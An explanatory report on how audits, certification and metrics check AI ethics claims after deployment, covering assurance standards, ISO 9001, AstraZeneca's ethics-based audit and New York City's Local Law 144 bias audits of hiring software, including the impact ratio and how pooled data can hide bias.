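# Audits, Certificates and Metrics as Checks on AI Ethics Compliance After Deployment

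## How audits, certificates and metrics work in accounting and manufacturing

An audit is an independent examination of evidence against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. Modern auditing grew out of company finance. In 1844 the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act, which required directors to give investors audited accounts, and accountants formed their first professional bodies soon afterwards. Manufacturing has a parallel tradition, quality management, in which a firm documents how it works, measures the results and has an outside certifier confirm that it works as documented. Lawmakers, standards bodies and customers borrow heavily from both traditions when they check companies' claims that the artificial intelligence (AI) systems they build or use are fair, safe and accountable.

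### Three parties and an opinion

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is accountants' general standard for examining things other than past financial figures. Its examples of possible subjects include greenhouse gas statements, hiring procedures and the fitness of a software package, so it could reasonably cover an AI system too. Every engagement has at least three parties: a responsible party, who answers for the thing under examination; intended users, who will make decisions based on the report; and a practitioner, usually called the auditor, who cannot be either of the others.

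The IAASB lets the responsible party hire the auditor, as when a company commissions a check on its own sustainability report. The auditor must still be independent, meaning free from financial or other ties that could bias the conclusion.

Suppose a bank uses software to grant or refuse loans, and states that a member of staff reviews every appeal against a refusal within ten working days. An auditor can check that statement, but not "We treat applicants fairly", because the IAASB does not accept vague descriptions of expectations as criteria. Suitable criteria are relevant to the decisions of the audit report's users, complete, neutral, understandable and reliable. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances reach reasonably consistent results. A firm with vague criteria cannot solve the problem by asking for a less thorough audit, because the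 same requirements apply.

Then the auditor gathers evidence. More evidence may not make up for poor quality. The IAASB generally prefers evidence from outside the firm to evidence from inside it, what the auditor saw to what staff described, and a record from the time to a later recollection. At the bank, dated log entries would be better evidence than an interview with the head of complaints, and letters from the applicants might be better still. The auditor may take documents as genuine unless there is reason to doubt them. An audit is not meant to be exhaustive, so the auditor may also weigh the cost of more evidence against its usefulness.

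An auditor's conclusion can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states that the bank's claim is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of error, and states only that nothing came to light to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. In both cases, "material" means large enough to influence users' decisions. Limited assurance must still meet a loose minimum by raising users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". If the evidence does not support even that, the auditor must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or resign.

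At both levels, a conclusion about a process ordinarily covers the period under examination, and the practitioner offers no view on whether the process will keep working. This is a serious limit for a bank that replaces its lending model the week after the audit.

### Why auditors sample

The bank may have handled 40,000 appeals in a year. Reading them all would cost a great deal, so the auditor draws some at random and reasons from those. Say that 5% of the files are faulty, meaning that the review came late or never came. A single file drawn at random is sound with probability 0.95. Sixty files drawn at random are all sound with probability

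0.95^60 ≈ 0.046,

or about 4.6%. So if the auditor opens sixty files and finds nothing wrong, either the true fault rate is below 5% or the auditor has had the kind of luck that comes less than one time in twenty. The general formula is (1 − p)^n, for a fault rate p and a sample of n files. The size of the pile hardly enters into it. Sixty files do about as well for four million appeals as for 40,000, which is what makes sampling so attractive.

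By the same formula, if 1% of files are faulty, a sample of sixty will contain no faulty files about 55% of the time, and the auditor would need to sample 299 files to push that chance below 5%. A 1% fault rate across 40,000 appeals would affect 400 people. Faults that affect only a small group are just as easy to miss. If recent refugees make up 1% of those who appeal, a random sample of sixty will more likely than not include none of them, so an auditor who wants to check how the bank treats refugees has to sample their files separately. These calculations assume that the files are drawn at random, so the 4.6% figure doesn't apply if the bank chooses the sixty files.

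Software can now check every date in 40,000 files, so auditors have less need to sample when checking a criterion as mechanical as a deadline. Assessing whether the reviewer gave the appeal real thought still takes time and judgement on each file.

### Controls, and the three lines inside a firm

Files show what happened, but not whether good results were more than luck, so auditors also test internal controls, the procedures a firm uses to prevent, detect or correct failures. At the bank, one control might automatically alert a supervisor on the eighth day that an appeal goes unanswered. FRC Nigeria's *FRC Guidance Assurance Engagement on ICFR* (2024), which concerns internal control over financial reporting, divides this work into tests of design effectiveness and tests of operating effectiveness. To test design, the auditor asks whether the alert would catch late appeals if everyone used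 it as intended. To test operation, the auditor looks for evidence that the alerts went out and that supervisors acted on them.

The IAASB applies the same division to reports on companies that run services for others. A "type 1" report covers the description and design of the controls, and a "type 2" report also covers whether they worked throughout a stated period. A firm could therefore earn a clean type 1 report on an alert even if no supervisor has ever answered it.

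Much of the checking goes on inside the firm, before any outside auditor arrives. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, describes the division of labour in its Three Lines Model, and published a new version on 8 July 2026 as one of the IIA's *Statements of Position*. (Older readers may know it as the "three lines of defense".) Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, summarises the roles:

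- Managers and operating staff form the first line. They own the risks and run the controls from day to day.
- Specialist risk functions form the second. They advise the managers, monitor them and challenge them.
- Internal audit is the third. It gives independent assurance on how well the rest works, and takes no management decisions.

At the bank, the three lines would be the lending department, the compliance office and the internal auditors. Internal audit reports to the board so that a lending manager cannot suppress an unfavourable finding. The separation is less strict than in the diagram, however. The IIA allows a chief audit executive to take on second-line duties as well if safeguards are in place, and an auditor in that position comes close to auditing their own work.

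External auditors stand outside all three lines, and the public treats their results differently from those of internal auditors. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that outsiders do not regard internal audits of AI as credible and independent. This is partly because firms rarely disclose what their internal auditors found.

### Plan, do, check, act

Accountants want to know whether a statement is true, whereas factory managers use quality management to make the thousandth brake disc match the first and to find out quickly when it does not.

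The standard method is a loop known as plan-do-check-act. *Quality management according to ISO 9001*, from the Swiss SME Portal, explains that a company plans its procedures, carries them out as planned, checks whether they succeeded, and corrects them if they did not. The brake-disc maker sets a thickness and a tolerance, cuts the discs, measures a few from every shift, and resets the machine when the readings drift, perhaps using a control chart, a graph with limits that mark unusual variation. Metrics belong to the "check" step. The firm can continuously compare defect rates, returns and complaints with its plan, whereas audits happen only occasionally.

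A management system is the set of policies, roles, procedures and records an organisation uses to run this loop. NSAI's *ISO 9001 2015*, a guide from Ireland's standards body, describes plan-do-check-act as the foundation of every management-system standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The best known is ISO 9001, which covers quality. ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026* reports that more than a million organisations in 189 countries use it. A new edition came out on 16 September 2026.

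ISO 9001 can spread so widely because it is generic. According to the summary of the final draft in iTeh Standards' *Quality management systems* (2026), its requirements apply to any organisation, whatever its type, size or products. It therefore sets no thickness for brake discs and no acceptable error rate for software. The firm sets its own targets, though it must also satisfy its customers' requirements and the law. The auditor checks that the firm has a working system for meeting its targets, so the audit focuses on the firm's processes more than on the quality of its products.

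When an auditor finds that a firm has not met a requirement of the standard, the auditor records a nonconformity. If a factory is supposed to calibrate its gauges every six months and one gauge is a year overdue, calibrating it corrects the fault. Corrective action also requires the firm to find out why nobody noticed (the employee who kept the list may have left) and change the procedure to prevent a recurrence. A firm must correct such problems before it can receive a certificate, as 9001Council's *What Is ISO 9001?* explains. The first certificate follows a two-stage audit. After that, the firm undergoes periodic surveillance audits and a full recertification every three years, according to *ISO 9001 explained*, a guide by the certifier DQS.

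### The chain behind a certificate

ISO writes the standard but does not certify firms against it. Independent certification bodies do that. A national accreditation body may accredit a certifier, which means confirming that the certifier is competent and impartial.

Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, or Global ACI, is now the single organisation above the accreditors. It began work on 1 January 2026 and took over from two older international bodies, one for certification and one for laboratories, as ANAB explains in *Global Accreditation Cooperation*. It manages the agreements under which accreditors recognise one another's work, so that a buyer in Brazil can accept a certificate from a certifier accredited in Korea. According to ILAC, these agreements cover certificates for management systems, products, processes and persons.

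The new edition of ISO 9001 shows how a change to a standard passes from accreditors to certifiers to firms. Global ACI (2026) gave accreditors until 31 March 2027 to be ready to assess certifiers against the revised text. Certifiers must file their transition papers by 30 June 2027, and accreditors must decide on them by 30 September. From 31 March 2028, certifiers may issue new accredited certificates only for the 2026 edition. The change thus takes about eighteen months to reach a firm applying for its first certificate, and AI developers release new models far more often than that.

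Certification is voluntary, but government tenders and supplier approvals commonly call for it, as ISO acknowledges, and a firm that depends on such contracts may feel it has little choice.

### When to check, and what to look at

Ex-ante controls, such as design reviews, tests and impact assessments, take place before a system is released. Ex-post controls take place once it is in use, and concern what the system has done or how people have run it. In *The Certification as a Mechanism for Control of Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, Galán considers ex-ante control preferable in principle but hard to secure, because it depends on the goodwill of designers and developers. Galán recommends independent audits and certificates as the practical complement.

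Galán also counts a check on a finished product before its sale as ex-post. For AI, there is good reason to count a check as ex-post only once the system is in use. Some systems respond differently to the same input as they accumulate data, and users bring cases that no tester thought of. An inspection before sale will miss both. But Verma and colleagues warn that if auditors look only after deployment, remedies may come late and harm may spread in the meantime.

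Audits also differ in what they examine. In an output audit, the auditor examines a system's past decisions or its outputs on cases the auditor feeds in. A test of the bank's loan decisions for racial bias would be one example. In a process audit, the auditor examines the organisation behind the system, including who is responsible, what the procedures are and whether staff follow them. Certification to ISO 9001 rests on a process audit.

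Social scientists ran output audits on human decision-makers long before anyone ran them on AI. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that were similar except for the names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The economists could measure this gap without seeing any employer's hiring manual. A process auditor would have started with the manual and might well have found nothing wrong with it.

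Output audits have the opposite weakness. They cover one version of a system on one set of inputs, and a good score gives little idea of whether the firm would notice if the next version went wrong. Anyone who wants to know both how the current version performs and whether the firm would catch later problems has to pay for both kinds of audit.

### Transparency, accountability and comparability

Advocates of audits, certificates and metrics hope these checks will produce three results, but a check can produce one without the others.

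Transparency means that people outside the firm can get information about a system's design and data, how it reaches decisions and where the firm uses it. Verma and colleagues distinguish this from auditability, which is whether a system can be independently evaluated. A system can be thoroughly auditable but closed to the public, because the auditor can read the logs in confidence and the IAASB allows a practitioner to restrict the report to named users. Transparency should therefore be judged by the new information outsiders can read after the check.

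Accountability requires information, an identifiable person or firm that answers for the result, and someone who can make them put it right. Verma and colleagues quote ethics guidelines from the European Commission's expert group on AI that tie accountability to "adequate and accessible redress". If an auditor reports 400 unreviewed appeals to a bank's board and the board does nothing, the bank is still not accountable to the people who appealed.

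Comparability, the most demanding of the three, requires that two firms' results be measured the same way, so that a difference in results reflects a difference between the firms. The IAASB illustrates the difficulty with customer satisfaction. One company may count the complaints it resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, while another counts repeat purchases within three months. Both measures could be suitable criteria and both companies could earn a clean opinion, but readers could not tell from the two reports which company has the happier customers. Certificates are even less comparable, because two holders of ISO 9001 may have set different targets and still have certificates that look the same.

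### Rituals of verification

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, questioned auditing as a whole in *The Audit Society* (1997), calling audits "rituals of verification". In his account, auditors do look for fraud, but they mainly produce comfort.

Part of the argument is that audits change the firms they examine. Power had written a year earlier, in a line quoted by Verma and colleagues, that auditing is "an active process of making things auditable". A firm that expects an audit will create things an auditor can inspect, such as minutes, logs and signatures. The bank in the example will become very good at finishing reviews within ten working days, but the care that goes into each review is harder to document and may well decline. Power also observed that auditors had moved from checking the work itself to checking the firm's own system for checking it, which is a fair description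 of a management-system audit. Safety auditors call the result box-ticking, and it can do damage because people who believe a hazard is under control stop looking for it.

The other part concerns trust. People call in auditors because they do not trust managers, but few of them can repeat the auditor's work, so they have to trust the auditor just as much. Investors in Enron, an American energy company, learned how much they had depended on its auditor when the company collapsed in 2001. Accreditation has the same problem. Buyers rely on the accreditor to vouch for the certifier and on Global ACI to vouch for the accreditor, but no higher body vouches for Global ACI.

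Defenders of auditing can accept much of this. David Flint, in *Philosophy and Principles of Auditing* (1988), had already described the audit as a means of social control, through which people with a legitimate interest in someone else's conduct can hold that person to account. On this view, it is legitimate for an audit to provide comfort if its procedure is sound. Investors and managers have competing interests, and a regular procedure that both know in advance lets them do business, even though it cannot remove every risk. Shifting trust from individual companies to the auditing profession is also useful, because no shareholder can inspect a thousand companies, but regulators and journalists can monitor a profession with common criteria and reputations to lose. The rules also provide some protection against empty ritual by requiring auditors to reject vague criteria, keep a questioning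 mind and decline to reach a conclusion when the evidence is insufficient.

This is a good reply for financial accounts. Accountants have been arguing over their criteria since the nineteenth century, and when an auditor approves false accounts, the company's bankruptcy often exposes the mistake. The reply is less convincing for claims about ethics, where the criteria are new and failures can stay hidden. An applicant whom the bank's software wrongly refused may borrow elsewhere at a higher rate and never find out, so there is no event like a bankruptcy to expose the auditor's mistake.

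## AstraZeneca's audit against its own ethics principles

Many companies publish AI principles that read much like a bank's promise to treat applicants fairly, which gives an auditor nothing definite to check. An auditor could check a more specific commitment, such as answering appeals within ten working days. In late 2021 AstraZeneca, a drug company based in Cambridge, England, with about 76,000 employees, hired an outside firm to audit its use of AI against principles its board had published a year earlier.

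*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes AstraZeneca's audit as an ethics-based audit, a structured check of whether an organisation's past or present behaviour is consistent with moral principles or norms. Such an audit can go beyond legal requirements. PwC, EY, Deloitte and KPMG had all developed AI audits for their clients by then, but researchers had published very few studies of one inside a company, so AstraZeneca is a useful early case.

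### What the auditors examined

AstraZeneca uses AI to search for new drugs, analyse medical images and rank reports of side effects. The board's five principles, from November 2020, require data and AI to be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. A compliance document then broke each principle into more concrete sentences, though some are still vague. Under "fair", for example, the company promises to "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets", but also to treat people "fairly and equitably in the design, process, and outcome distribution" of its systems, which doesn't define what fair treatment is.

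The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of staff and auditor time. AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated it and the outside firm carried it out. The auditors reviewed how the company as a whole governed AI, then looked closely at selected projects. They interviewed managers and developers and read sample documents, but did not review source code or datasets in detail or test any model's outputs. This focus on process surprised some staff, including one who told the researchers, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

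Jakob Mökander, then a doctoral student at Oxford, observed AstraZeneca for a year, sat in on the audit meetings and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca funded the doctorate. The resulting thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, 2023), discloses both the funding and a non-disclosure agreement that prevents it from naming the auditor. The findings are not especially flattering to AstraZeneca, which is some reassurance. The research describes the obstacles the company met but does not measure whether the audit changed how any AI system behaved.

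The auditors reported to decision-makers inside AstraZeneca. The published accounts do not identify the projects audited, list the failings found or give the auditors' overall conclusion. The audit did very little for transparency, because patients, doctors and investors can read the principles and the academic research but cannot find out how well AstraZeneca was keeping to its principles.

### Trouble with scope, standards and measures

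AstraZeneca struggled to decide what counted as AI. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper written with AstraZeneca staff, reports that the question took up "countless meetings". Internal audit staff wanted a broad definition so that no risk would go unnoticed. Some managers and statisticians feared new paperwork for methods they had used for years. One insisted, "We are not doing any AI projects", and described the work as only large-scale analytics.

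The company eventually gave up on a definition and listed examples instead. A routine statistical test in a data analysis falls outside the rules, while an automated test that sorts patients into the arms of a clinical trial falls inside. This is sensible for developers, who can look for the nearest example. It helped the auditors less, because a list of examples does not provide an inventory of systems. Without one, they depended on the business to identify projects for close review. They could not draw a random sample, so they could infer little about other projects from the ones they reviewed.

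Agreeing on common standards was also difficult because AstraZeneca's business areas run themselves and had different ideas of risk. Research staff, many of whom work with patients or their data, thought of harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. Mökander and Floridi recommend uniform audits for compliance with rules and locally adapted audits for risk. The companion paper argues nearly the opposite, that laws vary too much for a uniform compliance audit but every part of the company can undergo the same open-ended risk audit if managers may explain risk in their own terms. Under either plan, a good risk result in research would mean something different from one in sales, so the results would not be comparable even within one company.

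AstraZeneca also struggled to apply its principles to systems it bought from suppliers. When the auditors asked about one system's training data, an employee answered, "I don't know to be honest. We don't have access to that data." Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company applies its rules only to systems it builds, managers may outsource the risky projects.

The auditors also had to decide how to measure success. Researchers have proposed more than twenty metrics for fairness alone, some of which conflict, and any metric tends to stop working once people aim at it (Goodhart's law). The auditors chose open questions over yes/no checklists, asking, for example, what evidence could show that a system is fair. One auditor thought follow-up questions produced the richest information. That is probably right if the purpose is to help developers think, and Mökander and colleagues conclude that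 the main purpose of metrics in AI governance is to start debates about ethics. But two auditors will ask different follow-up questions and may well reach different findings. AstraZeneca's audit had much in common with what the IAASB calls consulting, in which a professional gives advice for the client's benefit.

### Five tests for a criterion

Outsiders could rely on an audit against AstraZeneca's principles only if those principles met ISAE 3000's five requirements for criteria: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. Reliability, which requires different auditors to reach much the same result, is the hardest for an ethical principle to meet. Completeness is also difficult, because the criteria must cover every factor that could reasonably be expected to affect users' decisions.

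An audit can use principles that the company wrote itself, as AstraZeneca's did. The IAASB allows criteria designed for a single engagement, provided that users can see them and the result does not mislead. Criteria from the law or a recognised expert body are easier to accept, because auditors may presume them suitable if they are relevant to users' needs and nothing suggests otherwise.

The promise to treat people "fairly and equitably" is relevant, but it fails on reliability. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, offers a test for vague laws and regulations that works equally well for a company's principles. If two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as "properly prepared" under a rule, the rule is probably too vague, and management must write down how it has interpreted it. The auditor then judges the company against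 the rule and the interpretation together.

### From "our AI is fair" to a condition

Suppose a drug company uses software to read hospital records and flag patients who qualify for a clinical trial. The company states, "Our AI is fair." Over a year, the software reads the records of 1,000 women and 1,000 men. A panel of doctors reads the same records without seeing the software's answers and finds that 400 of the women and 500 of the men qualify. The software has flagged 352 of those 400 women, 450 of those 500 men and nobody else.

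One auditor considers the software fair only if it flags women and men equally often. It flagged 35.2% of the women and 45% of the men, so this auditor calls it unfair. Another auditor compares how often the software missed people who qualified. It missed 48 of 400 qualified women (12%) and 50 of 500 qualified men (10%), which this auditor considers close enough. Because two reasonable definitions of fairness give different results on the same records, the claim "our AI is fair" fails ICAEW's check. More careful engineering would not settle the dispute, because even a flawless tool would flag 40% of the women and 50% of the men, and the first auditor would still object.

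The company has to choose, and might write this:

*Of the patients whom the doctors' panel found eligible during the year, the share that the software failed to flag differs between women and men by no more than three percentage points.*

It would also have to specify how the panel settles disagreements and which record of a patient's sex to use. Any two competent auditors should then calculate a gap of two points and agree that the software passes.

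However, the condition leaves out much of the fairness principle. It covers only sex, so most of the 48 women could be over seventy, or from one ethnic minority, without affecting the result. Software that overlooked 40% of eligible women and 40% of eligible men would pass with a perfect score. The panel also applies the trial's own entry rules. If those rules needlessly exclude women who might become pregnant, the calculation omits them, though they may have the strongest complaint. Somebody at the company chose three points as the tolerable level of inequality, a figure that doesn't follow from the idea of fairness, and the auditor starts from that decision.

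Further conditions for age and ethnicity would fix some of this but add more thresholds to argue over. The condition gained reliability but lost completeness, and it is hard to see how any measurable condition could avoid that tradeoff entirely. As a partial remedy, the IAASB allows an auditor to examine one aspect of a subject when only that aspect has suitable criteria, though the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the whole subject. The company could then honestly advertise that auditors had checked its software's error rates for women and men, but not that they had found its AI fair.

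### Whether ethics is auditable at all

Some specialists think auditors should not audit ethics itself. Michel Jonquières, vice-president of the Académie de l'Ethique in Paris, argues that values, principles and morals are hard to audit, but that an organisation's ethical behaviour or its management system can realistically be audited once someone has compiled a set of specific requirements. Similarly, ICAEW's sample criteria for a code of behaviour cover whether a company has fairly described the policies and processes it uses to comply with its code, including any changes during the period, but not whether the code is a good one.

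A company can follow a procedure perfectly and still do harm. Suppose AstraZeneca's procedure required a manager to review the error rates before each release and sign the result. A manager who signed off a twenty-point gap in those rates would still have followed the procedure. Mökander and Floridi, who broadly favour ethics-based audits, accept that a process audit cannot verify claims about the effects of self-learning systems over time. Mökander adds that choosing between conflicting values remains a moral question, and that audits should not replace people's own ethical reflection.

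Defenders of process audits reply that a firm can be held to its procedures. No company can promise that its software will treat everyone well in every hospital, but it can promise that a named person will compare the error rates before each release and block any release with a gap above three points. If nobody made the comparison, an auditor can prove it, and everyone knows whom to ask about it. Process audits also cover future systems and require less access to trade secrets. They may help even before they begin. At AstraZeneca, the approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams when parts of the company had still not heard of the compliance document.

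This is a good reply to the claim that procedures don't matter, but a procedure binds a firm only if someone else can insist on it. AstraZeneca wrote the principles, helped choose the projects and received the results. The reply also concedes too much, because auditors can check outcomes as well as procedures, including the gap in error rates. A stronger criterion would specify both the measurement and what the company must do when the result is bad, but leave open whether three points was the right limit.

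### Voluntary audits in 2025 and 2026

Voluntary ethics audits have since become more common but not much more uniform. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, a study of the private sector, found that these audits follow the stages of a financial audit but tend to lack external reporting and measures of success, and to have little involvement from the people affected. They concentrate on bias, privacy and explainability and neglect other principles. In 2025, Verma and colleagues still listed the lack of standard tools and metrics among the field's main problems.

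*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed the literature on audits of how the parts of an AI system work together, a wider field than ethics. It counted more than 28 auditing approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role, most of the audits had no independent outside auditor, and about two-thirds were only concepts or proposals. The review concludes that these exercises resemble evaluations more than formal audits.

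Some companies now treat AI ethics as part of ordinary compliance. Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug company, says on its *Data ethics* page that it is extending its data protection programme, including its audits, to AI. AstraZeneca has aligned its AI principles with its general code of ethics and introduced staff accreditation in generative AI, according to IMD, a Swiss business school.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, drop the word "audit" because it suggests punishment after the fact. They propose a voluntary outside review, aimed at improvement, of how a firm built a system and how well it works. Reviewers interview everyone from executives to the people affected, score the system against a table of good practices and write a report with recommendations. The team tried this on a document-tagging tool at a large company and on a public agency's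 tool for allocating housing assistance, and six experts commented on the framework. The method found problems specific to each system, which is encouraging. But the researchers carried out both trials themselves, so the trials don't show whether independent reviewers would give the same system similar scores.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors define metrics and criteria themselves instead of just validating the company's approach. This would have removed one of AstraZeneca's advantages over its auditor. But if every auditor chose different criteria, customers still couldn't compare two companies. That would require someone with authority over both companies to impose the same criterion on each, as New York City has tried to do for hiring software.

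## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that the city was the first jurisdiction to require such audits of commercial algorithms. Every employer must use the same calculations and publish the results, whereas AstraZeneca chose its own criteria and published no results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules, postponed the start twice and began enforcement on 5 July 2023.

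### What an employer has to do

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning programs that use machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify or make recommendations about people. The program must also "substantially assist or replace" the employer's judgement in screening applicants or choosing staff for promotion. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), it does so only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way.

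Whether an employer needs an audit therefore depends on how it uses the software. Suppose two banks buy the same program for ranking résumés. The first needs an audit because it gives the ranking more weight than anything else, while the second doesn't because it gives equal weight to the ranking and a written test. Each bank decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and a bank that considers itself exempt doesn't have to tell anyone.

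DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers, sets out the rest of the law's scope. The job must be at an office in the city, at least part time, or be a remote job attached to an office there. The law covers software that screens applicants at an early stage, but not software that searches a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply, because those people have not applied yet.

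An auditor must not have helped to make, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial stake in either. Otherwise, anyone capable of impartial judgement can audit, because the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection doesn't approve auditors. The employer or the vendor hires the auditor. Only the employer is accountable to the city, although most employers lease their tools from vendors, who train and maintain the models.

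Auditors normally use historical data, the records of how a tool has treated real applicants, so the yearly renewal checks how the tool has worked in use. An employer new to a tool may rely on other employers' records or on test data. Test data is also allowed when there are too few records for a statistically significant audit. DCWP has set no standards for test data, but the published summary must explain where it came from. Auditors may not guess an applicant's race or sex when the records don't give it.

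Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio (explained below) for each group. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. The law lets these candidates ask for an alternative selection process, but under DCWP's rule, employers don't have to provide one.

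The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Davis Wright Tremaine (2022), a law firm, reproduces DCWP's penalty schedule, which sets the fine at $375 for the first violation, $1,350 for the second and $1,500 for each one after that. Under that schedule, an employer that used one unaudited tool for thirty days would owe $43,725 if DCWP fined it for every day.

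The law sets no pass mark, and DCWP's answers confirm that it lets an employer keep using a tool whatever the audit finds. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and DCWP refers such complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The Council relied on publicity, expecting that applicants could avoid employers with bad numbers and that employers and vendors would want better numbers to publish.

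### The impact ratio

The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. Suppose 500 men and 300 women apply for a job and the software selects 200 of the men and 90 of the women for interviews. The rates are 200/500 = 0.40 for men and 90/300 = 0.30 for women, so the impact ratio for women is

0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

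American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule as a benchmark for such ratios. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.75 therefore falls short, though six more women would have brought it up to 0.80. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace civil rights laws, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

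Auditors calculate the impact ratio for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups and the fourteen combinations of the two, but not for age, disability or pregnancy. They may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. DCWP illustrates the calculation with an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Only 25% of Asian women get a high score, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, so their impact ratio is 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool. The example includes only twelve Asian women, so one more high score among them would raise the ratio to 0.44. The law does not require auditors to test whether a gap that size could be due to chance.

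The city also specifies a metric, which AstraZeneca's principles did not. In the earlier clinical trial example, the city's metric matches the approach of the auditor who compared how often the software flagged women and men. Even the flawless version of that software would have an impact ratio of exactly 0.8 (40% divided by 50%), which is the threshold. The city's definition is reliable, because two auditors with the same records should get the same ratio, but the ratio doesn't measure whether the software selected the right people.

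Another reason to hesitate before demanding a pass mark is that the ratio doesn't show whether the software is worse than the recruiters it replaced. One commenter on the draft rule, in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, complained that recruiters scan a résumé for ten seconds, go with their gut and leave no record that anyone could audit. Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with fictitious résumés suggests that the commenter was right to worry about bias. A strict pass mark for software alone might send some employers back to a worse method. It would still be reasonable to require an employer with a ratio of 0.33 to explain it, which Local Law 144 doesn't do.

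### How pooling hides bias

DCWP lets an auditor combine the records of several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. The employers don't need to have hired for the same kind of job. Pooling is helpful for a small firm with a dozen applicants, whose own ratios would mean very little. It can also make a large bias disappear, as in this example with two employers:

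| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 for women |
| Employer B | 10 of 100 (10%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.33 for men |
| A and B pooled | 60 of 200 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 1.00 |

Both employers fall well short of the four-fifths threshold, but each can lawfully publish a perfect score. A woman rejected by employer A would find no reason for suspicion in its published audit.

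Pooling data from two employers can hide a bias even when it runs in the same direction at both. Suppose employer C is selective and attracts mostly men. It selects 80 of 400 men (20%) and 14 of 100 women (14%). Employer D is less selective and attracts mostly women. It selects 60 of 100 men (60%) and 168 of 400 women (42%). At both employers, the selection rate for women is 0.70 times the rate for men. But together they selected 140 of 500 men (28%) and 182 of 500 women (36.4%), so the tool would appear to favour women in the published audit. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

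The same tool can produce different results at different employers because each sets its own cut-off score. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues found in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that readers of a posted audit often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it. The city could have required each employer with enough applicants to publish its own ratios beside those pooled across employers. The auditor already has the records, so this would take little extra work.

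### Scores and the median

Some tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, DCWP replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The impact ratio is then a group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

Few employers interview exactly the top half of their applicants. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women on a 100-point scale. Half the men score 90 and half score 40, while half the women score 55 and half score 45. The median score is 50, and half of each group scores above it, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews everyone who scores over 80, it will interview 50 men and no women.

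The metric can also show a large disparity when scores differ only slightly. If every man scored 51 and every woman 49, the ratio for women would be zero, even though many employers would ignore a two-point difference.

Holistic AI, a company that performs these audits, warned DCWP in January 2023 that distributions with two peaks, like the men's scores above, could make the metric misleading. Giulio Filippi and colleagues criticised the metric in a paper the same year. Gerchick and colleagues report that Filippi's group proposed alternatives it considers more robust to the shape of the data and better suited to employers' cut-offs. DCWP adopted the metric anyway in April. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities at every point in the range of scores, which would expose the missing women at 80 but require a longer table. An employer that already has a cut-off could more simply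 report the selection rates at that cut-off.

### The criterion audit

The rule specifies what an auditor must calculate but gives little guidance on how to conduct an audit. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) propose a method called the criterion audit, modelled on financial auditing. All of them work for BABL AI, which has sold audits under Local Law 144 since 2022, so they know the practical problems and have a commercial interest in the solution.

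They define a criterion audit as an independent, external evaluation of whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a "normative framework" such as a law. The audit's criteria must be public, standardised, and specific enough for an auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion on each one. This is close to what the IAASB means by suitable criteria. The auditors must be trained and accredited, and they must publish at least some of the results. The audited company may pay the auditor if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest.

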